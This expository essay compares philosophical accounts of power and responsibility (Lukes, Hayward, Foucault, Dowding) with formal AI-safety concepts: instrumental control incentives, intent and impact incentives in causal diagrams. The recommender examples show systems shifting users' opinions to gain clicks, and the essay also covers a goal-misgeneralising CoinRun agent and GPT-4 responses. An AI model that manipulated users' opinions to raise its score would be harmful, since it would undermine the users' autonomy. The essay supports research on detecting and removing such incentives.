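In the 2005 edition, Lukes writes that it can make sense to see people as "powerful because responsible". This seems backwards, since we normally hold people responsible because they had the power to do something. *Great Power Great Responsibility*, a philosophy paper about Spider-Man, applies this point to omissions, arguing that a person can be responsible for something not happening only if he had the power to bring it about. Spider-Man, for example, blames himself for not stopping the burglar who later killed his uncle. If responsibility depends on power in this way, then explaining power by responsibility is circular.

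One can avoid the circle by separating two senses of "power", so that no judgement depends on a later one. In the thin sense, power is an ability, here the ability to find something out and to act differently. Whether an agent has this ability is mostly a factual question. An observer who knows the answer can then ask whether the agent is responsible for an outcome. Lukes calls the outcome an exercise of power over others only after responsibility is established. The drug company is responsible for the deaths because it was able to test the drug, and selling the drug was an exercise of power over patients because the company is responsible.

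Being responsible for an outcome does not amount to power without the ability to affect it. An insurer may be responsible for paying for flood damage, but nobody thinks it had power over the river. Lukes himself notes, in his dialogue with the political theorist Clarissa Hayward, that a person can be legally responsible for a bankruptcy he had no part in causing.

A smaller circularity remains, because whether the company "could have found out" depends partly on how much effort one could reasonably expect of it, which is already a judgement about responsibility. Two people could agree about what the company did and what every possible test would have cost, and still disagree about whether it exercised power, because one of them expects more from drug companies. This would not trouble Lukes, who thinks that reasonable people can agree on the facts and disagree about where power lies. But it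 means that his concept cannot settle whether the company was negligent, since one has to decide that before applying the concept.

Abizadeh accepts that power and responsibility go together, but denies that people are responsible only for what they can choose. People resent a friend who regularly forgets special occasions, or who shows contempt without meaning to, although nobody decides to forget or to feel contempt. If this resentment is appropriate, tying power to responsibility supports a wider concept of power than Lukes's, one that might not require the agent to have had a choice.

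### A housing market that nobody controls

Hayward also thinks Lukes's concept is too narrow, but she is concerned with outcomes that no single agent controls. In *On power and responsibility* (2006), she objected that his sharp line between power and structure excludes many serious and unequal limits on people's freedom. She and Lukes continued the argument in their 2008 dialogue, mostly by discussing housing in older American cities.

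The white families who moved to the suburbs wanted to protect their savings and get good public services for low taxes. Factories were also automating or leaving, and the cities' tax base shrank just as many African-Americans were arriving from the rural South in need of affordable homes. Hayward and Lukes both recognise that most people would blame a landlord who turned away black tenants, but not a family that moved to a suburb.

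Lukes holds that the landlord exercises power, as do politicians and officials who could change the housing supply but fail to. He classifies the rest of the shortage as structure.

Hayward replies that this line hides constraints that people made and could change. Suburban zoning laws forbid blocks of flats, and local governments spend the taxes they raise only on services for their own residents. Even an official who votes for such a law has limited choice, because she answers to local voters, who don't include the people who could live there only if there were flats to rent.

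Her best example is the Federal Housing Administration, an American agency that insured mortgages. From the start of its mortgage programme until the early 1960s, it insured close to a third of new housing in the United States, and less than 2% of the mortgages it insured went to African-Americans. It made racial segregation in a neighbourhood a condition of a favourable rating. The officials who designed these rules fit Lukes's account quite well, because they were identifiable people whose decisions favoured one group and harmed another. By 2008 the agency had long since stopped discriminating, but its loans had given white homeowners an interest in the value of houses in segregated suburbs, which they could keep protecting without disliking anyone.

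This is awkward for Lukes. A black family looking for a home in 2008 could face much the same obstacle as its grandparents did, but he would have to attribute much of the earlier obstacle to power and the later one largely to structure. Some writers who warn of gradual disempowerment by AI describe a similar pattern, in which many separate decisions to rely on machines leave people with less control.

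Lukes answers that people can study, criticise and change structures without calling them power. He also points out that Hayward is appealing to the power of agents when she urges people to act together to change these structures. His concept covers more of her example than it first appears to, because it includes people who could help to remedy a problem they did not cause. A state governor who could overrule the suburbs' zoning laws would have power over the housing market, even if she took office long after the suburbs passed them.

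His main worry is that talk of structure gives powerful people an excuse, which he illustrates with the flooding of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. The American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, said that the Constitution made state and local officials the first to respond. Others blamed "the system". Hayward and Lukes recount that a county sheriff in Michigan sent food, water and a rescue team, ignoring his governor's plea to wait for a formal request. The sheriff's decision shows that some officials had more choice than others admitted, although sending a county's rescue team is a much smaller step than sending combat troops into an American city.

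Hayward accepts the danger but thinks that Lukes's language creates a similar one. A defender of the suburbs can say that nobody intended the inequality and no bad person caused it, so there is nothing to put right. She gives an example from US discrimination law. When Earl Warren led the Supreme Court, a pattern of discriminatory effects could be enough to win a remedy. Under his successors, Warren Burger and William Rehnquist, people had to show that a public official or body had intended to discriminate, so the same housing pattern might no longer count as discrimination.

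Hayward and Lukes do agree that blame is only one kind of responsibility. Hayward takes from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young the idea of political responsibility, which people share for outcomes they help to produce even when none of them is at fault. Unlike blame, which is mostly about what somebody did in the past, political responsibility is also about who should help to change things. A family that moved to the suburbs may deserve no blame, but it has a responsibility to understand how the suburb's rules affect people outside it and to join with others to change them. Lukes accepts the distinction too, but he stresses the politicians and officials whom voters can call to account.

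Their agreement makes the dispute about the word "power" less important, but it still matters because, on Lukes's view, the more widely people spread the decisions behind a harm, the less power the harm involves. A suburb's residents could reduce the power in their housing market just by abolishing the planning office and leaving everything to private contracts between neighbours. The families outside would be no freer and would have nobody to petition.

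### Power that nobody holds

Michel Foucault, the French philosopher and historian, separated power from particular agents much more thoroughly than Hayward does. As Lukes presents him, Foucault thought that power works through everyday practices that form people's habits and their ideas of what is normal, and is not something that people own and use. He was fascinated by the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates can never be sure that nobody is watching. They learn to watch themselves, so the prison hardly needs guards. Foucault found similar pressure where people feel free. For example, people who have rejected old rules about sex may obey new ones about being slim and tanned.

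Lukes admires Foucault's questions about how people come to comply. But he thinks that, without the dramatic language, much of the theory amounts to the familiar observation that societies socialise their members. If all socialisation is power, the concept no longer helps us tell a bully from a good teacher. Late in his life Foucault drew such a distinction himself, reserving "domination" for fixed, lopsided relations that leave people very little freedom.

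Lukes has continued to attribute power only to agents. In a preface carried by Circus Bazaar, which he wrote in 2025 for a new publication of his book, he says that people do not attribute social and political power to impersonal structures or forces, or to machines or algorithms. On this view, a video company's recommendation system would have no power over its viewers, however much it changed their tastes. The company would exercise power if it could have found out what the system was doing to them and could have trained it differently. Such a company would often find it hard to plead ignorance, because it keeps records of what people watched before and after each change to the system, whereas a supermarket chain has no comparable record of who used to chat outside the baker's.

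### Power or luck

To keep power separate from passive benefit, the British political philosopher Brian Barry proposed calling some passive beneficiaries lucky. Lukes and Haglund explain that he defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the increase in that probability if you try. An agent has more power the more opposition it could overcome. A farmers' union might have a 90% chance of getting the subsidy it wants without lobbying, and a 92% chance if it lobbies. The union is very lucky but hardly decisive while ministers already agree with it. Measuring its power would require knowing how well it would do against ministers who disagreed.

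The political scientist Keith Dowding built on this idea. He told Zan Boag in an interview for *New Philosopher* that British farmers had puzzled him. They were about 2% of voters and did not live mainly in marginal constituencies, but both Conservative and Labour governments had tended to do what the farmers wanted. One explanation was that farming was strategically important after the war, so the government wanted the same things as the farmers. Dowding calls such groups systematically lucky, because the way society works keeps giving them what they want.

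Dowding says the same about capitalists in a democracy. Politicians want to win the next election, which discourages them from trying to replace capitalism, so capitalists often do not need to intervene. He thinks capitalists may also have power, but that this is a separate empirical question, which depends on whether they are able to respond when somebody challenges their interests or were only lucky.

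Dowding also warns against assuming that whenever some people are powerless, others must be keeping them that way. A group may fail because of a collective action problem, in which everybody would gain if enough people campaigned but each would rather leave the work to the others. The warning is useful, but Dowding defines social power as the ability to change other people's incentives *deliberately*. Under that definition, no unintended effect can be an exercise of social power, so his separation of power from luck partly depends on the requirement of intention, which Lukes rejects.

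Lukes and Haglund argue that chance can explain a lottery win, but chance alone cannot explain why outcomes match a group's interests year after year. They also deny that capitalists' favourable position is an accident. Countries with a social democratic history, such as those in Scandinavia, distribute income differently, which suggests that how well capitalists do depends a lot on political choices. They add that powerful agents can create or worsen collective action problems. In the United States, weak legal protection makes it risky to form a union, and companies can often afford to prolong a dispute until the workers run out of money. In the American South, racist attitudes kept white strikers from joining with black workers against mining companies, and the companies benefited from this division whether or not they had encouraged it.

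These objections show that "luck" is a poor explanation of lasting inequality, but they do not quite show that everyone who benefits from it has power. Someone who inherits shares in a mining company may gain from decisions that others made before she was born and have no say in what the company does now. Bosworth (2021) argues in *Power obsessed* that systematic luck is also hard to distinguish from legitimacy and from having information. Ministers might agree with farmers because voters think farmers deserve help, or because farmers know more about farming than the ministers do.

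Abizadeh asks whether the outcome would change if the beneficiary's preferences changed, as he does with the mafia godfather. People with a reliable water system benefit from it without having power, because it would keep supplying water even if they came to prefer kombucha.

Abizadeh contrasts this with a government that keeps taxes low because businesses would otherwise leave. If the businesses started to want better-educated workers, and therefore higher taxes to pay for schools, the government would raise taxes. He says the businesses have power because policy follows their preferences, even if none of them has ever threatened to leave.

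More surprisingly, he says the same about a small business owner who cannot leave because of his family. The government sets taxes to suit the owners who can leave, but this man's preferences normally change with theirs, so he keeps getting what he wants. Barry's account seems better here. If this owner alone wanted higher taxes, they would not change, so he is lucky to want the same things as people who have power. The title of Dowding's reply to his critics, *Individually lucky, collectively powerful*, suggests a similar distinction between the single owner and the group.

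Abizadeh's question could also help with the case of the farmers. It is hard to tell whether they had power while they and the government both wanted more food. The best evidence would come from a year when farmers wanted to produce less and ministers wanted them to produce more.

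## Influence as a means: incentives and intent in causal diagrams

British farmers and ministers may never have had a disagreement that would show how much power the farmers had. Researchers studying an AI system can often answer a similar question before anyone builds it, because engineers decide what to train it to maximise and usually know much about what affects that quantity.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) discusses a system that recommends posts to the users of a website. The designers want posts that suit each user, so they score the system by how many clicks it gets. They do not want it to show people polarising posts to make their clicks more predictable, but changing users' opinions could be a means to more clicks.

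### Drawing a decision

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision. A rectangle represents the decision (here, the choice of posts), and a diamond represents the utility, which the agent tries to maximise (here, the number of clicks). Round nodes represent anything else that matters, such as the user's opinion. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second.

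The simplest diagram of the recommender has three nodes and three arrows:

- posts → clicks, because some posts attract more clicks than others whatever the user's opinions are
- posts → opinion, because reading posts can change what people think
- opinion → clicks, because people click on things that fit what they think

An arrow pointing into the decision would show what the agent can observe before it decides. For example, if the system has a record of the user's past clicks, an arrow runs from that record to the posts. The arrows must not form a loop.

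To help predict what an agent will try to influence, a diagram has to be causal, meaning that its arrows run from causes to effects. Wet ground is evidence of rain, so a purely statistical diagram could draw the arrow between them in either direction, but nobody can make it rain by wetting the ground.

Calculations also require a rule for each node, which gives its value from the nodes that point into it and some element of chance, such as the user's mood or whether her bus arrives. The decision node has no rule until the agent supplies one, called its policy, which assigns a decision to everything the agent might observe. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility, which is the average score over all the ways that chance could turn out.

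The basic theory covers a single decision, but a series of posts can count as one decision if the system fixes the series in advance.

### Cats and pandas

Suppose the system has to choose between two feeds, one with five posts about cats and one with five posts about pandas. It shows the posts one at a time, and a user who doesn't click on a post leaves the site. Users click on each cat post with probability 0.5. They are less interested in pandas, and click on the first panda post with probability only 0.4. But anyone who clicks on it is so charmed that they click on all the others.

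With the cat feed, the chance of at least one click is 0.5, the chance of at least two is 0.25, and so on. Adding up the five chances gives an average of 0.97 clicks per user. With the panda feed, 40% of users click on all five posts and the rest click on none. The average is 2.0, so the optimal policy is to show pandas.

Some of those clicks depend on the change in the user's opinion. To find out how many, one can ask how many clicks the panda feed would get if users' opinions were what they would have been had the system shown cats. This is a nested counterfactual, because it puts one hypothetical inside another. If the system had shown the user cats, her opinion of pandas would have stayed the same. If she sees the panda feed with her opinion held at that value, she clicks on every panda post with probability 0.4, including the later ones, and the average falls to 0.66.

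We can do the same for the cat feed. If liking pandas makes no difference to how people feel about cats, the cat feed gets 0.97 clicks whichever opinion they have.

| Feed shown | Clicks if opinion is as it would be after cats | Clicks if opinion is as it would be after pandas |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Pandas | 0.66 | 2.0 |

The first click changes the user's opinion, which changes her later clicks, so the diagram seems to contain a loop. One can avoid this small technical problem by letting the opinion node stand for the opinion a user would have after clicking on the first post. Users who didn't click have left, so their opinions can't affect the score.

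Let U be the number of clicks, O the user's opinion and d an alternative decision. Then $O_d$ is the opinion she would have under that decision, and $U_{O_d}$ is the number of clicks the actual posts would get if she held that opinion. If d is the cat feed and the actual posts show pandas, the average of $U_{O_d}$ is 0.66.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) explains the same idea with a lecturer who is deciding whether to put a lecture online. This might improve test results, perhaps because students can replay the difficult parts, but it might also worsen results by lowering attendance. One can ask how students would do if the lecture stayed offline but attendance fell to what it would have been with the lecture online. Although no real course would combine those conditions, the question isolates the part of the effect that goes through attendance.

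In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Everitt, Fox and colleagues think about it another way, by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through a chosen variable, and the other affects it in every other way. For the recommender, one copy would determine the user's opinion and the other would determine what she sees on the screen. If changing the opinion copy alone would change the score, the system has an incentive to control her opinion.

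### The instrumental control incentive

The definition makes this precise. There is an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some alternative decision d gives

$$E_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}] \neq E_{\pi^*}[U]$$

where E is the average, given whatever the agent has observed. In words, the agent's expected score would be different if X took the value it would have had under another decision, with everything else about the actual decision left alone. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, extends the definition to groups of variables. In the panda example the two sides are 0.66 and 2.0, so there is an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion.

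Under an older approach, an agent had an incentive to control a variable if it would benefit from setting that variable, whether or not it could. Carey and colleagues point out that a chess program would then always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way to do so. The newer definition covers only influence that the agent actually has, and it excludes side effects that don't affect the score. For example, if every optimal feed made users go to bed later, but their bedtimes didn't affect clicks, there would be no instrumental control incentive on bedtimes.

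The definition requires the scores to differ under *every* optimal policy. Suppose the cat feed also got 2.0 clicks. The system could then get the best possible score without changing anyone's opinion, so there would be no instrumental control incentive on opinion. It might still choose the panda feed, since both feeds would score the same.

An instrumental control incentive requires only that the scores with and without the influence differ, in either direction. Imagine a news site whose sensational stories get ten clicks per visit but make readers dislike the site. They would get twelve if readers didn't mind them. Sober stories get eight, so the system runs the sensational ones. Because ten differs from twelve, there is an instrumental control incentive on readers' opinion of the site, although the system gains nothing from being disliked. The incentive is to stop their opinion from falling.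 In the terms used for the village, the readers' dislike is a side effect, and it reduces the site's clicks. An instrumental control incentive therefore doesn't always show that an agent is using its actual effect on people as a means.

### What the arrows can settle

Engineers rarely know the click probabilities before they build a system, but they can answer part of the question using only the diagram's arrows. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through that variable to the utility.

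There can be no incentive without such a route. If no arrows lead from the decision to the variable, the variable has the same value whatever the agent decides, so giving it the value it would have had under another decision changes nothing. If no arrows lead from the variable to the utility, changing the variable can't change the utility. Either way, the two sides of the definition are equal.

The other half of the proof shows that any diagram with a route can be given rules that create an incentive. The agent picks 0 or 1. Each node along the route copies the one before it, and every other node is always 0. The utility therefore equals the agent's choice, so the agent picks 1. If the variable in the middle is then set to the value it would have had if the agent had picked 0, that 0 passes along the rest of the route, and the utility drops from 1 to 0.

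This proves only that some numbers would produce an incentive; the actual numbers may not, even though the diagram is the same. Suppose that clicking on the first panda post makes users only slightly fonder of pandas, so that they click on each later one with probability 0.45. The panda feed then gets about 0.71 clicks, and the system shows cats. With cats on the screen, users' opinion of pandas makes no difference, so there is no instrumental control incentive on it. The incentive appears only when the probability of clicking on later panda posts rises above about 0.63, because the panda feed then gets more clicks than the cat feed.

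The test is therefore mostly useful for ruling incentives out. In the village, no route runs from the supermarket chain's decision through the villagers' morning conversations to its profits, at least if people buy the same amount of food whether or not they have talked to anybody. So the chain has no instrumental control incentive on the conversations. But a route does run through the butcher's closure, because his remaining customers have to buy their meat somewhere. This is true of both the ordinary chain and the predatory one, so telling them apart requires looking at their accounts.

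Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the arrows don't show which of two incentives is stronger, and that the method depends on knowing what causes what. They think the second limitation is less of a problem here than elsewhere in science, since many of the arrows follow from how designers choose to build and score a system. Designers can also remove a route, for instance by giving the system a path-specific objective, which ignores clicks gained by changing opinions. The system could still change opinions as a side effect, which researchers describe with a separate concept, the impact incentive.

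### Why an agent chose one policy over another

An instrumental control incentive is a fact about a task and the best ways of doing it. It doesn't show why a particular agent acted as it did, because the agent may not be very good at the task or may be wrong about how the world works. To say that an agent intended to influence something, we need to know why it chose its policy, given what it believed.

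In 2018 Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a mathematical definition of intent, based on the idea that an agent who acts to bring something about would have less reason to act if it were going to happen anyway. Jonathan Bennett had asked whether each bomber would still fly if the effect were removed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead ask whether the agent would still act if the effect were guaranteed. If the children were certain to die anyway, Terror Bomber would not need to fly, but Strategic Bomber would still have a munitions plant to destroy.

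*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to burn down the garage if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

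This is a strict notion of intent, closer to Bertrand Russell's view of power than to Dennis Wrong's, because it excludes effects that the agent foresaw but didn't want. Lawyers also use a broader notion, oblique intent, which covers side effects that were almost certain to follow. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) extends Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition to cover these side effects. It also notes their strong assumption that the agent assigns a utility to every possible outcome and always maximises it, which few company directors do.

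People often have several reasons for doing something, none of which would be enough alone. Ward and colleagues imagine that Alice gives to charity to help, to make her friends think well of her and to get the tax deduction, but would keep her money if she got only one of these. If she were guaranteed the tax deduction either way, keeping the money still wouldn't be as good as giving it, so the simple test implies that she didn't intend to get the deduction. The formal definition therefore lets one guarantee a group of effects together and treats every effect in the group as intended. The group has to be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it would be enough. Giving also puts Alice on the charity's mailing list, but receiving the newsletter can't belong to a minimal group, because the group would work just as well without it.

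The agent's own beliefs also matter. In an old philosophical example that Ward and colleagues borrow, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis got the result he wanted but didn't intend to get it that way, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. A diagram for judging intent therefore has to represent the world as the agent believes it to be.

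### Repairing the definition

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner distinguished intending to influence a variable from intending a particular outcome. A surgical robot may operate to influence whether a patient lives, but it intends only that the patient survives. In their account, an agent intends an outcome if it intends to influence the relevant variable, the outcome is possible under its policy, and no possible outcome is better.

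Ward and colleagues show that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention gives backwards results for a video recommender that is rewarded for keeping people watching. Sometimes a user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the system its highest possible score, although it has no way of making people fall asleep. Under the definition, the watching counts as intended only when the user is asleep. When a user stays awake and watches because of the system's recommendations, the outcome isn't the best possible one, so it doesn't count as intended.

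Ward and colleagues repair the definition by attaching intent to an outcome in particular circumstances. To test whether the system intended the user to watch, they guarantee that outcome only in a chosen set of circumstances and ask whether another policy would then do just as well. The set must be as small as possible, so it excludes circumstances in which the user falls asleep, because guaranteeing that she "watches" then would change nothing. They prove that under the new definition an agent can intend only outcomes that its decision actually causes, according to its own model of the world.

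An AI system's model of the world is hard to examine, so they also propose a test that uses only behaviour. Under this test, the system intended an outcome if it acts differently when that outcome is fixed in advance. They prove that the two definitions agree for an agent that always responds optimally to such changes and never switches policy unless it gains by doing so.

They apply this to CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs to the right and collects a coin at the end of the level. Other researchers had trained an agent on the standard game and then put the coin directly in front of it. The agent carried on to the end of the level. Guaranteeing the coin didn't change its behaviour, so it had not been running in order to get the coin. Agents trained with coins in many different places did change course, so they intended to get the coin.

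The test gave more mixed results when applied to the language model GPT-4. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 had intended to get him an ambulance, which seems reasonable. But GPT-4 also translated French instructions for making an explosive, and refused to once the user said he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him how to make it.

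More likely, the extra sentence made the request look more suspicious. Bennett's question to the bombers has the same problem, because the answers depended on what else the pilots inferred. On paper, one can fix an outcome and leave everything else unchanged, but a sentence added to a prompt is also evidence about its author.

### Adding the effect and taking it away

Ward and colleagues kept Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's idea of guaranteeing the effect. Carey calls this additive intent, because it adds the effect to a policy the agent rejected. He observes that one can also do the opposite and take the effect away from the policy the agent chose, which he calls subtractive intent.

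Let $\pi^*$ be the policy the agent chose and $\pi'$ an alternative that scores less. There is additive intent to influence a variable if it belongs to a minimal group Z for which

$$E^{\pi'}[U_{Z_{\pi^*}}] \geq E^{\pi^*}[U]$$

In words, the rejected policy would have done at least as well as the chosen one if Z had come out as it does under the chosen one. There is subtractive intent if the variable belongs to a minimal group for which

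$$E^{\pi^*}[U_{Z_{\pi'}}] \leq E^{\pi'}[U]$$

so that the chosen policy would have done no better than the rejected one if Z had come out as it does under the rejected one.

Carey does not discuss cats and pandas, but we can apply his two inequalities to them if we assume that the system's beliefs about its users are correct. The system chose to show pandas, which get 2.0 clicks, over cats, which get 0.97. To test for additive intent, we give the cat feed the opinion that users would have after seeing pandas. It still gets 0.97 clicks, which is less than 2.0, so changing opinion doesn't satisfy the inequality. Clicks are the only other node that could, and giving the cat feed the panda feed's clicks does satisfy it. Because clicks are enough without opinion, the set containing both isn't minimal. The system therefore had additive intent to influence clicks but not opinion.

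To test for subtractive intent, we show pandas but leave opinion as it would have been after cats. The feed then gets 0.66 clicks, less than 0.97, so the system had subtractive intent to influence opinion when it chose pandas over cats.

The two forms disagree because the change of opinion helps only when the feed contains pandas. Adding it to the cat feed doesn't make that feed as good as the panda feed, but the panda feed wouldn't be chosen without it. They can also disagree the other way. Suppose that a rejected feed gets one click, and that the chosen feed gets three because it is habit-forming and also changes opinions, though either effect alone would produce three clicks. Giving the rejected feed the change of opinion raises it to three, so there is additive intent. Removing the change from the chosen feed leaves it at three, so there is no subtractive intent.

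Subtractive intent seems to give the better answer about the pandas. The system chose a feed it would not have chosen if people's opinions had stayed the same, so the change in their opinions is hard to describe as a by-product.

The additive answer also depends on how we draw the diagram. Suppose we add a node on the arrow from posts to clicks, for the posts as they appear on the user's screen. This node only copies the decision, so the system and its users behave as before. But we can now give the cat policy both the panda posts on the screen and the opinion that goes with them, and it gets 2.0 clicks. Neither is enough alone, since the opinion without the posts gets 0.97 clicks and the posts without the opinion get 0.66. The two form a minimal group, like Alice's reasons for giving to charity, so the system now has additive intent to influence opinion. Yet adding a node to the diagram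 can hardly have changed the system's reasons for showing pandas. The subtractive answer is the same in both diagrams.

Carey proves that the same test on the arrows applies to both forms of intent and to the instrumental control incentive. All three are possible if a route runs from the decision through opinion to clicks, and impossible otherwise. The arrows therefore can't be used to tell them apart, because they differ only in the model's numbers.

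In the news site example, both forms of intent improve on the instrumental control incentive. If readers disliked the site while it ran sober stories, those stories would get fewer than eight clicks, so the site has no additive intent to make readers dislike it. If readers didn't dislike the site while it ran sensational stories, those stories would get twelve clicks, so it has no subtractive intent either. Both results are right, because the dislike only reduced clicks.

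But influence that matters can also fail to count as intended under both forms. Suppose people like pandas a little more, and click on the first panda post with probability 0.6. The panda feed now gets 3.0 clicks, or 1.38 if opinion doesn't change. The cat feed still gets 0.97, so the system chooses pandas either way. In the simple diagram, this choice therefore involves no additive or subtractive intent to influence opinion, although more than half of the clicks depend on the change. The influence would count under F. M. Kamm's version of Bennett's question, which is only whether the effect gave the agent *some* reason to act. The instrumental control incentive comes closer to her question, and it is present here because the change in opinion raises clicks from 1.38 to 3.0.

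A different comparison can also reveal the intent. Suppose the system could have shown five dull panda posts, which people click on just as readily at first but which charm nobody. Both these and the charming posts would get 1.38 clicks if opinions didn't change, so there is subtractive intent to influence opinion in choosing the charming posts over the dull ones. The system had a good enough reason to prefer charming pandas to cats without changing anybody's mind, but its only reason to prefer them to dull pandas was the change of opinion.

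## Influence as a side effect: impact incentives

Suppose the designers of the panda system stop rewarding it for changing people's minds and score it only on the clicks it would get if opinions never changed. Users still click on the first panda post with probability 0.6. The panda feed scores 1.38 and the cat feed 0.97, so the system shows pandas. Everybody who clicks on the first panda post still comes to love pandas, so the system changes the opinion of 60% of its users.

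The system would score 1.38 whatever its users came to think of pandas, so it gains nothing by changing their opinion. It therefore has no instrumental control incentive on that opinion and no formal intent to influence it. But the change still happens whenever the system does its task as well as it can. Carey introduced the impact incentive to cover this kind of side effect as well as influence that the agent uses as a means.

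### The definition

To find out whether there is an impact incentive on a variable X, one first chooses a baseline policy $\pi'$, a way $\delta$ of measuring the distance between two values of X, and a threshold c. There is an impact incentive if every optimal policy $\pi$ gives

$$E[\delta(X^{\pi}, X^{\pi'})] > c$$

where $X^{\pi}$ is the value of X under the policy $\pi$. In words, doing the task as well as possible always moves X, on average, by more than c from where the baseline would have left it. The comparison is between the same user, in the same mood, under two different policies.

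For the panda system, let the baseline be the cat feed, and let the distance be 1 if a user ends up with a different opinion of pandas and 0 if not. Seeing cats doesn't change this opinion, and seeing pandas changes it for 60% of users, so the average distance is 0.6. There is therefore an impact incentive on opinion at any threshold below 0.6.

Unlike the tests for intent, the test for an impact incentive depends only on whether optimal behaviour changes the variable. Carey's example is a recommender that shows persuasive videos, which change users' preferences but which users would have clicked on even with their original preferences. The morning conversations in the village are a similar case, since they had no effect on the supermarket chain's profits. If every profitable way of running the store ends the conversations, there is an impact incentive on them, relative to a baseline of not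 building the store.

### What the arrows can rule out

The diagram alone is also enough to test whether an impact incentive is possible. Carey proves that one is possible exactly when the variable and some utility node both lie downstream of the decision, even if they are on separate branches. The new scoring meets this condition because arrows run from posts to both opinion and the score, although nothing connects opinion to the score.

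The variable has to be downstream of the decision because the distance is zero if the decision can't affect it. The utility has to be downstream too, because if the decision can't affect it, all policies have the same utility and are therefore optimal. That includes the baseline, which is at zero distance from itself, so not *every* optimal policy moves the variable.

The other half of the proof reuses the agent that picks 0 or 1, and the nodes along both branches copy its choice. The agent picks 1 to get the best score, which also sets the variable to 1. Under a baseline of always picking 0, the variable would have been 0.

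A variable passes the instrumental test only if there is a route from the decision through the variable to the utility. Both the variable and the utility are then downstream of the decision, so the variable also passes the impact test. But a variable can pass the impact test without passing the instrumental test, as the users' opinion does under the new scoring.

The three versions of the panda example differ as follows, again with the cat feed as the alternative and the baseline.

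| Chance of a click on the first panda post | What the designers score | Instrumental control incentive on opinion | Subtractive intent to influence opinion | Users whose opinion changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Actual clicks | Yes | Yes | 40% |
| 0.6 | Actual clicks | Yes | No | 60% |
| 0.6 | Clicks if opinions never changed | No | No | 60% |

The system that chose panda posts because they change opinions changed fewer opinions than the system that gained nothing from changing them. Users in the last two rows see the same posts, click on them equally often and end up equally fond of pandas.

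The site's owner may also have an incentive to change users' opinions, which remains even when the system's own incentive is removed. The system in the last row scores 1.38, but its users actually click 3.0 times on average, and the owner can sell advertising on all of those clicks.

### Keeping the effect out of the score

The last row assumes that the designers know how many clicks they would get from people whose opinions never changed. Since real users' opinions do change, somebody has to predict this number. Carey and colleagues warn that the prediction must not include the effect of changed opinions. They suggest using a model that treats posts as independent of each other, or one trained on data in which each user saw only one post.

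Suppose the engineers instead train the model on old records of the panda feed. If the chance of a first click is 0.4, the model predicts 2.0 clicks for pandas, but the correct figure for users whose opinions have not changed is 0.66. The system then chooses pandas over cats only because pandas changed earlier users' opinions, even though no arrow leads from the present user's opinion to the system's score.

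*Discovering Agents* (2022) raises this problem for a redesign that Everitt and colleagues had proposed, in which the system maximises clicks predicted from a model of the user's original opinion. If that model comes from past user data, the predictions would change if people reacted to posts differently, and the system would adapt. One could reasonably describe such a system as influencing people in pursuit of its goal. The panda system's influence is a side effect only if its designers have avoided this.

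### Choosing a baseline, a distance and a threshold

Carey's definition leaves the baseline, the distance and the threshold to the analyst, and each can change the answer.

The panda feed's average impact is 0.6 if the baseline is the cat feed. It falls to 0.3 if the site would otherwise have tossed a coin for each user, because half of the new panda lovers would have seen the pandas anyway, and to zero if the site was already showing pandas. In the village, not building seems the obvious baseline, but even then the main street would have emptied if a rival chain had been about to build on the next field.

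The choice of baseline matters even more when an agent's influence comes from doing nothing. US Steel's silence had no impact on pollution controls in Gary if the baseline is silence, but it may have delayed them for years if the baseline is announcing that it would accept them. Steven Lukes also had to choose a baseline, and he based his choice on what the company could have been held responsible for not doing. The formal definition works with his baseline but gives no reason to prefer it.

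The choice of distance determines how small changes to many people compare with large changes to a few. Suppose a site has a thousand users. One feed moves each of them by one point on a hundred-point scale of political opinion, while another moves only ten people, but from one end of the scale to the other. The average change is one point in both cases. Squaring each change before averaging gives 1 for the first feed and 100 for the second. Both calculations are valid, but someone worried about extremism would probably prefer to square the changes.

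Nobody can watch the same person react to both feeds, so Carey suggests comparing the distribution of opinions under each policy, using a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Researchers could estimate this by showing the feeds to different groups. But the divergence misses changes that cancel out. If a feed turned a hundred cat lovers into panda lovers and a hundred panda lovers into cat lovers, the distribution would stay the same and the divergence would be zero.

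The threshold serves the same purpose as Lukes's requirement that an effect be significant, and it is just as open to argument. At a threshold of 0.5, there is an impact incentive in the last row of the table but not in the first, where the system changes only 40% of opinions. Carey describes impact incentives as covering every variable that has an instrumental control incentive. This is true of the incentives that the diagrams allow, but with actual numbers it holds only with a suitable baseline and a low enough threshold.

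### Comparison with Wrong and Lukes

Carey developed these concepts for AI systems rather than for disputes about social power, but we can compare them with the views of Dennis Wrong and Lukes. Formal intent resembles a strict reading of Wrong's definition, since both leave out effects that played no part in the agent's choice. The closest formal equivalent of the foreseen effects in Wrong's later concession is an impact that the agent's own model predicts.

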